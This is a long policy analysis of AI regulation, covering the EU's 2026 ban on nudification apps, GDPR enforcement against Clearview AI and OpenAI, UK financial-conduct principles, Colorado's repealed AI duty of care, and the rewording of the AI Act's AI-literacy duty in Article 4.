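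Criminal law on child sexual abuse material applied to the worst images. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise sharing certain faked sexual images without consent, but they have until June 2027 to do so. Victims could sue under national laws that protect privacy, dignity and the right to one's own image. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission opened an investigation of X under it in January 2026. The AI Act's transparency duties, which took effect in August, require a label on deepfakes, but a label does not restore the privacy of the person shown.

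None of these provisions was an outright ban on selling software that makes fake nude images of real people. The rules for very large platforms did not cover a small nudification app, and the police could prosecute its users one by one while the app stayed on the market.

The new ban began to apply about eleven months after the Grok images. This was fast for the European Union, which had needed more than three years to pass the AI Act, but a bill to amend the Act was already under discussion. The EU's data protection bodies delivered their opinion on the bill on 20 January. Member states agreed their position on 13 March, and the ban was on the agenda for the trilogue of 28 April, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026). Parliament approved the agreed text in June, according to a later Council document. The ban became law in July, and companies had until 2 December to comply.

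EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the ban rushed in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) and argues that lawmakers should have used the Act's existing procedure for reviewing the prohibitions. A review would have given them more time to test the wording, but it would not have changed the law by itself. The apps would have stayed on the market while the Commission prepared another amendment.

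Parts of the ban are precise. It covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The preamble lists which body parts count as intimate, and excludes cartoonish pictures and partly nude ones that do not reveal those parts. A faked picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini is therefore generally outside the ban, although many users had asked Grok for such pictures. The clear definition makes the ban easier to apply but leaves out a closely related harm.

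Whether the maker of a general tool such as Grok breaks the ban depends on terms that are open to interpretation. The maker breaks it if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can produce them without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Since January 2026, the maker of a popular image generator can hardly claim that it did not foresee the problem, so a case would probably depend mainly on the safeguards.

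The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images. The preamble is more lenient and accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing them. If users make a million attempts in a week and the filters stop 98% of them, the system still produces 20,000 images. This may be the best current filters can do, but few of the people depicted would call it reliable. The preamble suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and responding to reports of abuse, but gives no acceptable failure rate.

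Lawmakers had good reason to leave this open. A ban on every system that can make such pictures could have outlawed many ordinary image generators, and a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date.

### Too detailed and too thin

Critics who find the Act too detailed can point to its overlap with other long laws. For example, the maker of an industrial machine with an AI safety component had to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU accepted part of this criticism. In the Digital Omnibus, they largely exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements so that the machinery regulation can cover the AI risks. They also promised smaller companies a simplified form for technical documentation.

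Some of the simplifications make the text longer. Article 6 now states that systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or efficiency, are not safety components. The next paragraph adds that a system is nevertheless a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer may well need a lawyer to work out how the two provisions fit together. Diver described this problem, in which drafters reduce over-inclusion by adding complexity.

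Other critics think the Act does too little outside the high-risk list. Mantelero calls its protection of individuals and society minimalist. He thinks that without a core of principles, much depends on the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers of high-risk systems must carry out. Parliament had asked for this duty, and the Council's 2023 negotiating note proposed a "light version" that covered fewer deployers and required less assessment. EDRi welcomes the Omnibus keeping the duty, but warns that deployers can now refer to their data protection assessments instead, which may narrow the assessment to data protection risks. It also criticises the Omnibus for weakening the safeguards on AI literacy.

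Even the full assessment would not help the car insurer's customers, because the insurer's pricing system is not on the high-risk list. The Omnibus now allows the insurer, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data to look for bias, but explicitly does not require it to. Equality, data protection and consumer law still apply, so the insurer is not free to discriminate. But the AI Act does not require it to test its data or put a competent person in charge of oversight.

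The two criticisms are compatible, because the Act concentrates its detail on a limited set of uses. Adding car insurance to the list would protect the insurer's customers better, but it would also bring the full set of requirements and the paperwork the first group of critics dislikes. A general duty of fairness would be lighter, but it would have to be more precise than Parliament's version to meet Mantelero's objections. For now, Article 4 requires the insurer to help its staff understand how the pricing system could harm customers, but the Act does not require anyone there to act on what they learn.

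## How binding principles have worked outside the AI Act

The general principles that the European Parliament wanted in the AI Act never took effect, so there is no record of how they worked in practice. But British financial regulators have enforced their own principles for more than twenty years, and European data protection authorities have used theirs against AI companies. Colorado based an AI law on a general duty of care but repealed it before it applied to anyone.

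### Payment protection insurance

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), whose move towards principles Black studied, had eleven Principles for Businesses. Principle 6 required a firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". Principle 7 required it to communicate in a way that was "clear, fair and not misleading". The FSA could fine or publicly censure a firm that breached a Principle. Customers could not sue over a breach of a Principle, but they could generally sue over breaches of the FSA's more specific rules.

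The Principles had their biggest test in a dispute about payment protection insurance (PPI), which covers a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, the borrower cannot work. Banks sold it to millions of people, often badly. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, upheld 89% of the PPI complaints it received in the year to March 2009. In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to assess such complaints and listed common failings in past sales. The FSA relied partly on the Principles, and the British Bankers' Association challenged it in court.

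The banks argued that firms should not have to pay compensation for breaching a Principle that customers could not sue under. They also argued that the FSA had already decided what fairness required when it wrote specific rules for selling insurance, and could not use the Principles to add to those rules.

The argument about refunds shows how the Principles might require more than the specific rules. Suppose a customer pays £1,500 up front for five years of cover on a loan and repays the loan after one year. A proportionate refund would be £1,200, but the policy returns only £600. The specific rules required the salesperson to provide a written summary of the policy and tell the customer that it was important to read it. They did not cover the rest of the sales talk. A salesperson could therefore praise the policy, never mention the refund, hand over an accurate summary and still comply with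 the rules on summaries. The FSA thought that the Principles could require the salesperson to mention the refund aloud.

Mr Justice Ouseley agreed with the FSA in the High Court case *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011). He held that the Principles "stand over the specific rules", so a firm can follow a rule and still breach a Principle. The FSA was not contradicting its rules, because it required nothing that they forbade. The judge also accepted that the banks' argument would leave gaps. For example, no specific insurance rule prohibited selling PPI to someone the seller knew could never claim on it. If specific rules displaced the Principles wherever the two overlapped, the FSA would have to write a rule for every aspect of a sale, including sales methods that firms devised to avoid the existing rules.

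The ombudsman had more freedom than the FSA, because the law required it to decide each complaint by what was "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". The judge said the ombudsman could award compensation for breach of a Principle alone. But if the firm had followed the relevant rules, the ombudsman had to say so and give adequate reasons.

The banks accepted the judgment. *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (Fountain Court Chambers, 2011) reports that the FSA's measures were estimated at the time to cost them £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. By April 2021 firms had refunded over £38.3 billion, according to *PPI complaints*, a page by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which in 2013 took over the FSA's work on how firms treat their customers.

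Many of the refunds would have been due under the specific rules anyway, so the Principles should not be credited with the whole sum. The FSA said that specific rules covered "pretty well" all of the common failings on its list. The ombudsman's lawyer told the court that the ombudsman had never upheld a PPI complaint on the Principles alone against a firm that had complied with the specific rules. The judge was not sure of this from the decisions he saw, but he too expected such cases to be very infrequent.

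Some of the later refunds were for undisclosed commission and came from another broad norm. In *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance* (2014), a lender had not told a customer that commissions took 71.8% of her PPI premium. The FSA's insurance rules did not require disclosure, but the UK Supreme Court found the relationship unfair under a general provision of consumer credit law. When customers later complained about commission on this basis, firms paid in nearly 66% of cases, according to the FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline Progress Report*. A principle covered what specific rules missed more clearly here than in most of the mis-selling complaints.

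The Principles did much less to prevent the bad sales. Both they and specific rules already applied when the FSA took over the regulation of insurance selling in 2005, yet in July 2008 the ombudsman service's chairman wrote to the FSA of "widespread and regular failure" by many firms to comply with its rules and insurance law. PPI is therefore good evidence that a principle can support compensation after a bad sale, but not that it guides salespeople beforehand.

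The banks also had a reasonable objection about predictability. They showed the court a 2006 decision in which the ombudsman had rejected a complaint about a disproportionate refund because the documents disclosed it. They contrasted that decision with later ones against firms that had apparently supplied accurate summaries. The ombudsman service denied changing its approach and said the complaints had changed. But a bank that read the 2006 decision could easily have thought a written warning was enough.

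### The financial crisis and the Consumer Duty

The FSA's broad approach fared worse when banks themselves got into trouble. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, needed emergency support in September 2007 after its short-term funding dried up. In an internal audit published the next year, the FSA found that it had assigned too few people to the bank and had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about the weaknesses of their business model or properly reviewed its own supervisors' work. *The Turner Review* (2009), by the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, criticised the authority for concentrating on whether banks had the right systems and processes instead of challenging their strategies. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that year that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles.

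Most of the criticism concerned how the FSA supervised firms, although Sants's remark suggests that the principles were at fault. Banks also had to meet detailed international capital requirements, which did not prevent the crisis either. So the episode is stronger evidence against letting firms interpret principles without close supervision than it is for detailed rules.

The FCA kept the Principles and in July 2023 added a more demanding one, the Consumer Duty. Under it, a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Three general obligations support it: to act in good faith, to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed provisions cover products, price, customers' understanding and support. The FCA judges a firm by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm in its position, so the duty is closer to an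 obligation of means than its reference to outcomes suggests. Customers cannot sue over a breach, but they can complain to the ombudsman.

The Duty has begun to replace some rule-making. The FCA writes in *Our Consumer Duty focus areas* that it relies on the Duty as much as possible instead of creating prescriptive rules. *Consumer Duty board reports* (2026), by the consultancy Oxera, gives two FCA market studies as examples, one on paying for insurance in instalments and the other on products such as life insurance. In both, the FCA preferred to push for better outcomes through supervision.

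Firms must monitor what happens to their customers and report on it to their boards every year. In the second year's reports, the FCA found stronger governance but wanted further progress, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026). Other reviews found more basic weaknesses. Tuahene's *FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow-ups in accordance with Consumer Duty* (2026) reports that the regulator criticised firms for reacting to problems instead of anticipating them, overemphasising the benefits of products and following up too little with customers.

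In July 2026, three years after the Consumer Duty took effect, the FCA found that some firms' monitoring frameworks did not clearly define good and poor outcomes or explain the thresholds for telling them apart, according to the law firm publication *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026). *FCA Review*, by the law firm CMS, reports that firms also could not show whether changes to their products or services had improved matters for customers. Some relied too much on complaints, which miss harms that customers have not noticed.

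For example, a bank might rewrite its overdraft letters in plain English and record the change in its board report. It can then show that it made an effort, but it will not know whether the letters worked unless it checks whether fewer customers run up charges by mistake.

Linklaters' *On Consumer Duty, some inspiration*, a law firm's comment on an early review of retail banks, points out that many of the FCA's criticisms were about evidence, not conduct. A bank may therefore treat people well and still be criticised for weak records. The reviews mostly examine how firms monitor and report, and they have no comparison group of customers without the Duty. The improvement in governance is therefore evidence of change inside firms, but it does not show how much better off customers are.

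### Data protection principles and AI companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, sets out its principles in Article 5. Organisations must handle personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner", collect the data for specified purposes, use no more than they need and keep them no longer than necessary. Under the article's accountability principle, they must also be able to demonstrate that they comply. An inspector can therefore ask an organisation for its reasons and records, and missing records can themselves be a breach. The GDPR's principles are binding, unlike those in the AI Act's preamble, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

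European regulators have applied such principles to an American company, Clearview AI. It collects photographs of faces from the internet, by its own account more than 60 billion of them, and sells face searches mainly to law enforcement. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined it €20 million for having no legal basis for its database and for breaching the principles of transparency, purpose limitation and storage limitation, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reports in *Facial recognition*. The Greek authority fined it the same amount for breaching the principles of lawfulness and transparency, according to the EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*.

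Both authorities also found breaches of more specific provisions. Clearview had not given people the information that the GDPR requires, for instance, and had not appointed a representative in the EU. It is therefore unclear from these decisions whether a fine for breaching a principle alone would survive a legal challenge. But the principles did cover the practice before lawmakers wrote a specific rule for it. The AI Act's ban on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images applied only from February 2025, about three years after the Italian fine.

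But although the law covered Clearview, the company ignored its fines and kept operating, as the trade publication PPC Land reports in *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Its fines in the EU, including the French and Dutch penalties, came to nearly €100 million, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in October 2025 because Austrian law can make executives personally liable.

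In Britain, Clearview went to court over a £7.5 million fine that the Information Commissioner imposed in May 2022 under the UK's version of the GDPR. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner lacked jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal largely reversed this in October 2025 and sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law, according to Slaughter and May's *London calling*. Before that decision was made, Clearview obtained permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. One question in the appeal is whether UK law covers a foreign company's services to foreign police (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). More than four years after the fine, the courts are still dealing with jurisdiction. Slaughter and May find it unsurprising that the Commissioner has settled other recent cases to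 avoid such resource-intensive appeals.

The Garante's case against OpenAI also failed on jurisdiction, but the authority had already changed the company's conduct. In March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI suspended access in Italy and restored it after committing to measures that the Garante had set out. Within weeks, the Garante had turned a general privacy principle into specific requirements. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, since it wanted Italian users.

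The fine came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, breached the principle of transparency and failed to run an information campaign the Garante had ordered earlier.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in the European Economic Area deals with one lead authority for its cross-border activities. OpenAI had no such base when the investigation began, but the Irish authority recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have passed the unfinished case to Ireland, as other national authorities had done. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't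 even close* reports that the judge decided only this point and did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal.

In *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Cross-Border Data Forum calls the annulled decision the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe on generative AI. The Forum finds the breaches hard to contest but doubts that the fine was proportionate, given that Clearview had been fined a similar amount for what many people consider mass biometric surveillance. Clearview did not pay its fine. Developers still have no final decision from this case on what "fairly" requires when training a model.

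Neither the Rome court nor the British tribunals rejected a fine because the principles were too vague. A precise ban would have run into the same problems, because Clearview could have ignored that too and the Garante would still have been the wrong authority. The weakness is more in enforcement than in wording, and it is not limited to AI. PPC Land cites EDPB figures showing that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, totalling €47,000. A low number of fines does not prove weak enforcement, since an authority can resolve a complaint by getting a company to correct its mistake. But the Portuguese authority itself blames a paper-based procedure that takes time and legal expertise the authority lacks.

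### Britain's voluntary AI principles

Britain first tried general AI principles without making them binding. In the white paper *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* (2023), the government set out five: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields and powers. It did not put them in statute at first because it feared new legal requirements would hold back innovation, but it expected to consider later whether to give regulators a duty to have regard to them.

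The principles therefore get their force from other laws. If a bank's chatbot misleads customers about a loan, the FCA can act under the Consumer Duty, regardless of the white paper's transparency principle. Where no regulator has a comparable power, the five principles add little. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that no regulator comprehensively oversees recruitment and employment, where an unfair AI system can do a lot of damage.

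The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, and the five principles still had no statutory force. Keeping the promise would not have turned the principles into duties for every firm that uses AI, because it concerned only a handful of developers.

### Colorado's duty of care

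Colorado put a general duty into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required developers of high-risk AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had a similar duty. A developer that followed specified provisions, such as giving deployers certain information about the system, was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could rebut that presumption. This was close to Braithwaite's combination of a general principle with more specific provisions beneath it, except that Colorado's specific provisions were also binding.

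Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. They failed to agree on a revision in 2025 and moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Technology companies warned of high costs, and opponents challenged the law in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

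The new law drops the duty of care along with the required impact assessments and risk programmes. According to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026), it relies mainly on disclosure about automated systems that materially influence important decisions. Suppose a landlord uses software to score prospective tenants. The landlord would have had to take reasonable care under the old law that the scores did not discriminate, but now must only tell applicants about the software and give rejected applicants further information. A landlord could do both and still use a discriminatory score, although ordinary housing discrimination law would apply.

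The replacement is easier to check, but somebody still has to decide when a score "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. The state's Department of Law published draft rules on these questions in October 2026, less than three months before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also said that the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

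That promise does not satisfy businesses. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the promise does not bind the attorney general or define such violations. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations, or for a grace period. Consumer groups want stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued for them with two other groups in comments in October.

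Colorado's 2024 law was never implemented, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, so it provides little evidence on whether a duty of care works. Its repeal also does not show that businesses reject principles as such, because they objected to the cost of the whole law, including annual impact assessments and other detailed requirements. The legislature removed the duty before any decisions could clarify "reasonable care", which shows that a broad duty needs enough political support to survive until someone can enforce it.

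### What the effective principles had in common

PPI and the brief Italian ban on ChatGPT are the clearest cases in which firms acted because of a general principle, although specific provisions also applied in both. In each, someone could turn the principle into a concrete demand, and the firm would lose more by refusing than by complying. The principles that applied to Clearview were just as binding, but the authorities had no comparable power over a company that could keep operating from the United States.

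The evidence is strongest for redress. A PPI customer could complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman without paying a lawyer, and the ombudsman's decision bound the bank if the customer accepted it. People made over 32.4 million complaints to firms, and no regulator could have inspected that many sales. Publicity may also have helped. The FCA spent two years advertising the August 2019 deadline for complaints, and people made 3.7 million complaints in the first ten months of the campaign, 63% more than in the ten months before. However, the deadline also gave people a reason to act, so the increase does not measure the effect of advertising alone. These figures concern compensation, and do not show that banks sold their next products more fairly.

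Redress would be harder to arrange for breaches of an AI literacy duty than it was for PPI, where each customer had a policy, a premium and a loss in pounds. If an untrained loan officer misreads an AI score and rejects an application, the applicant may never learn why, and the AI Act gives her no claim to compensation for a breach of Article 4.

The evidence that supervisors need good funding comes from failures. The FSA found that it had too few people on Northern Rock, and Portugal's authority says it lacks the time and expertise to punish more breaches. Both self-assessments are credible, but neither measures what more staff would have achieved. Funding alone is also not enough. Ireland's authority had imposed about €2.8 billion in GDPR fines by 2024, but noyb said in 2025 that only 0.6% of the authority's fines against major companies had been collected, with much of the rest under appeal.

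The evidence for guidance is weaker than its popularity suggests. The FSA's list of common failings set out what banks should look for in old PPI sales, but it coincided with pressure from the ombudsman and a court judgment, so its separate effect is unknown. Firms under the Consumer Duty have had years of guidance and examples of good practice, yet the FCA still finds some that have not defined a good outcome. The examples may have helped the firms that improved, but no comparison shows by how much.

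Past decisions probably help for a different reason, because they give a firm cases to compare its own conduct with. The FSA could draw up its list of failings partly because the ombudsman had already dealt with thousands of complaints. This effect is inferred from how the regime developed, not measured, and the banks' 2006 example shows that early decisions can also mislead. A new principle has no past decisions, so its first years are the hardest for an organisation that wants to obey it.

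## Wording a literacy duty: the versions of Article 4

Organisations had to comply with Article 4 from February 2025 with no past decisions to guide them, and its wording changed within eighteen months. The old and new versions look similar, but in the period between them the European Commission and most national governments were ready to remove the duty from organisations altogether.

### From Parliament's draft to the 2024 Act

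The Commission did not include a literacy duty when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. Parliament added it during the negotiations. The legal affairs committee of the European Parliament (2022) suggested a paragraph for the preamble saying that the Act needed a policy of education and training to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The committee already described literacy as skills, knowledge and understanding, as the Act does now, but did not say who should provide the training.

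In June 2023 Parliament turned the idea into an article, which it placed next to its general principles. According to the European Parliament's summary, the EU and its member states were to promote a sufficient level of AI literacy across sectors, including among people affected by AI, such as job applicants. The article also required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level among their staff. A level was sufficient if it helped providers and deployers comply with the Act.

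In the final Act of 2024, Article 4 contained only the duty on organisations. They had to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" (as worded in the European Parliament's summary of the Act) among their staff and other people who use AI on their behalf. Negotiators had added "to their best extent", moved the explanation of "sufficient" to the preamble and loosened it. Literacy was now supposed to give people the insights they need to comply with the Act and enforce it.

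This explanation works for a company that builds recruitment software, because its engineers need to know a lot to meet the Act's requirements. It works badly for the bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot. The bakery has almost no other duties under the Act, so its staff would need to know almost nothing to comply. But the Act's definition of literacy includes awareness of AI's risks and possible harms, and to meet that definition they would need to know more. The 2024 text did not specify which standard applied, so the bakery had to work it out.

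### The negotiations of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Commission sent the European Parliament and Council of the EU a proposal to end the duty on organisations. Instead, the Commission and the member states would "encourage" providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. This was the same target as before, but organisations would have had no legal duty to meet it.

The Council of the EU agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and accepted this approach. It wanted to add to the preamble that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states coordinate their work on the Act, would recommend common objectives, according to the negotiators' table comparing its text with the European Parliament's. It also wanted to remind organisations there that other provisions, such as the one on overseers of high-risk systems, could still require them to train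 people.

In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects member states' comments from February, Estonia objected to shifting the duty to governments. It thought AI literacy was relevant to every role and necessary for competitiveness, and proposed that governments help organisations, especially small ones, to meet the duty. Ireland asked for guidance on what the change would mean for member states and their market surveillance authorities.

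Parliament wanted to keep a duty on organisations, which law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026) calls a central point of contention. On 26 March it voted by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for amendments requiring organisations to take steps to help improve their staff's AI literacy, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* reports. The Commission would have to issue guidance on how to do so, according to *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* by the Portuguese innovation institute IPN. A European Parliamentary Research Service note (2026) adds that the Commission and member states were to support AI literacy in wider society.

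Parliament had already conceded a good deal in its new text, which asked organisations to support literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) records that the two sides reached an agreement on 6 May and that the member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June in place of its March amendments.

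The table compares the versions. The last column is an inference from the wording.

| Version | Who must act | What they must do | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | EU and member states; providers and deployers | Governments promote literacy, including among affected people; organisations take measures to ensure a sufficient level among staff | An organisation's measures are missing or too weak to produce a sufficient level |
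| AI Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level among staff and others using AI for them | No measures, or clearly less effort than the organisation could have made |
| Commission, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage organisations to ensure a sufficient level | A government or the Commission gives no encouragement; organisations cannot be in breach |
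| Council, March 2026 | Commission and member states, with advice from the AI Board | Encourage organisations, with common objectives | As in the Commission's version |
| Parliament, March 2026 | Providers and deployers; Commission | Organisations take measures to support staff literacy; the Commission issues guidance | An organisation takes no such measures, or the Commission issues no guidance |
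| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers; Commission and member states; AI Board | Organisations take measures to support the development of literacy; governments help them; the Board makes recommendations | An organisation takes no measures, or ignores what its staff know and how they use AI; one employee's ignorance is not enough |

The final text is closest to Parliament's position on who owes the duty. The Board's recommendations come from the Council's position, and the help for organisations resembles what Estonia had asked for. The Commission failed to keep a duty out of the text, but much of its argument against one is still in the preamble.

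### Was the 2024 duty an obligation of result?

The change is commonly described as replacing an obligation of result with an obligation of means. Lawmakers encouraged this view in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), where they describe the old Article 4 as an obligation "to ensure AI literacy" of staff and omit its qualifier, "to their best extent".

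With those words included, the description is wrong. An organisation that had done its best complied with the 2024 text even if some of its staff remained below a sufficient level. The 2024 duty was therefore already an obligation of means, but a demanding one, because organisations had to make their best effort to reach that level. The new duty mentions neither the level nor the best effort.

Suppose an insurer gives its 40 claims handlers a two-hour course on an AI tool that scores claims for fraud, and ten of them fail a short test at the end. Under the 2024 text, the ten failures would not have put the insurer in breach by themselves, but they would have raised the question of whether it could have done more. A second session for ten people is cheap, so an insurer that refused to hold one would have struggled to argue that it had done its best. Under the new text, the course counts as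 a measure that supports literacy, and the insurer does not have to guarantee any individual's level. Its compliance would be harder to defend if it had given the claims handlers a course designed for software engineers, because it must still consider what its staff know and how they will use the system.

The phrase "to their best extent" could make the duty lighter or heavier, depending on an organisation's resources. A bakery with four employees could say that an hour with a free online guide was the best it could manage, but a bank with its own training department could not. The new text has no similar reference to an organisation's resources, although lawmakers changed the wording partly to help small firms. The factors it lists concern the staff, the context and the people affected by the system. A sensible authority would probably still expect less of the bakery, but the bakery can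 no longer cite the old phrase to support its case.

The sentence about not guaranteeing anyone's level of AI literacy probably changes less than it seems to, because the 2024 text did not require a guarantee either. It mainly reassures employers who had read "ensure" but not the words after it.

### Practical examples and the AI Board

Two new paragraphs cover support for organisations. Under Article 4(2), the Commission and member states must help providers and deployers, particularly small and medium-sized firms, meet their duty. The Commission must also use its online information platform for the AI Act to publish practical examples of how to comply.

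The examples resemble the non-binding rules that John Braithwaite recommended, but unlike harmonised standards, they create no presumption of compliance. If the Commission publishes an example of a small shop holding a one-hour session on checking a chatbot's answers, a bakery can copy it and have a good argument that it complies. An authority could still reply that the bakery also uses AI to plan staff shifts and has trained nobody for that. The article sets no deadline for the examples, although organisations already have to comply with the new wording.

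Under Article 4(3), the AI Board must adopt recommendations, including common objectives. These are addressed to the Commission and the member states, so they cover what governments should promote and only indirectly what an employer should do with its own staff. They could still matter if they lead the twenty-seven member states to offer similar help and have similar expectations.

The Board has to take European competence frameworks into account, which are lists of the skills that a particular group should have. In recital 8, the part of the preamble that explains the new article, lawmakers give as examples the Digital Competence Framework for Citizens and an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. The Council had originally suggested the citizens' framework together with frameworks for educators and for organisations. The framework for organisations looks the most relevant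 to a duty on employers, but it is missing from the final text. A school framework may help a government plan its curriculum, but a hospital cannot use it to work out what a radiologist should know about a diagnostic system.

### The case for softening the duty

In recital 8, lawmakers argue that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. They also say AI literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The Commission wrote that phrase to explain why organisations should have no duty, but lawmakers now use it to introduce one.

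The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied the proposal reports a more specific objection. At a meeting in September 2025, businesses and public authorities complained that nobody knew what a "sufficient level" was and that market surveillance authorities would have wide discretion to decide. The Commission also surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to start meeting parts of the Act early. About 54% of respondents said that Article 4 had caused them extra costs because they were unsure what it required, even though they had already been training their staff.

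This is the most persuasive evidence for changing the text. Kaplow's analysis predicts this extra cost for a principle. Paying for a lawyer's opinion on the word "sufficient" does not teach a firm's staff anything.

However, the new wording only partly solves the problem, because a firm must still work out how much training counts as "measures". That is easier than the old question of how much its staff must know, since a firm can count courses more easily than it can measure understanding. But an employer who holds one short session a year may still wonder whether that is enough.

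Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, supported the Commission's more radical plan for AI literacy, according to a longer briefing that Parliament's research service published before the European Parliament and Council began to negotiate. The Commission reports that larger companies tended to ask for changes to the law, whereas small ones put much more emphasis on guidelines, toolkits and other support. In a panel of small firms, 30% named uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules as a difficulty, and 18% named access to standards, guidance and similar tools. These answers concern the whole Act. They are better evidence for the help that Article 4(2) now promises than for ending the duty, although lawmakers mentioned smaller firms in particular when they described the burden.

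The Commission also claimed that the duty did not achieve its objective. Its evidence was about costs and uncertainty, and did not measure what employees had learned. The duty had applied for only nine months when the proposal appeared, and no national authority was supervising it yet. Parliament and the Council dropped the claim from the final preamble.

### The €222.75 million estimate

The Commission calculated that ending the duty would save businesses up to €222.75 million a year:

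1,650,000 firms × 13.5% × €1,000 = €222.75 million

The first number is how many EU firms have ten or more employees. The second is the share of these firms that use AI, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Multiplying the two gives 222,750 firms. The third number is what Article 4 costs each of them per year beyond the training they would provide anyway.

The first two numbers come from statistics, but the €1,000 is a guess. The Commission started from its survey of AI Pact signatories, which ran for two weeks in September 2025 and received 44 responses, almost half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. About 36% of respondents put their extra annual cost at up to €10,000, 17% at between €10,000 and €50,000, 3% at between €50,000 and €100,000, and 8% at over €100,000. The published figures do not include the remaining answers.

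These answers imply an average far above €1,000. Even if every respondent paid only the lowest amount in their chosen range, and those without a published answer paid nothing, the average would be about €11,400. The Commission argued that the true average must be much lower, because large companies, which have more people to train, were overrepresented, and because companies also train staff without a legal duty. Both are good reasons to reduce the figure, but they do not show by how much. The saving would be €67 million at €300 per firm and €668 million at €3,000.

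The Commission acknowledged some of this uncertainty by writing "up to" €1,000 and "up to" €222.75 million. The summary table at the end of its document and Parliament's research briefing both omit "up to" before the €222.75 million.

The estimate leaves out the costs to firms with fewer than ten employees, although Article 4 applies to them too and they make up 94% of the EU's 26.1 million small and medium-sized firms. If, hypothetically, 5% of these very small firms used AI and each spent €100 a year on the duty, they would add about €123 million. The estimate also omits public authorities, such as a city council whose staff use a chatbot to answer letters. The number of firms using AI is also growing, and the Commission calculated that savings could reach €1.24 billion if the EU met its target of 75% of firms using AI in 2030.

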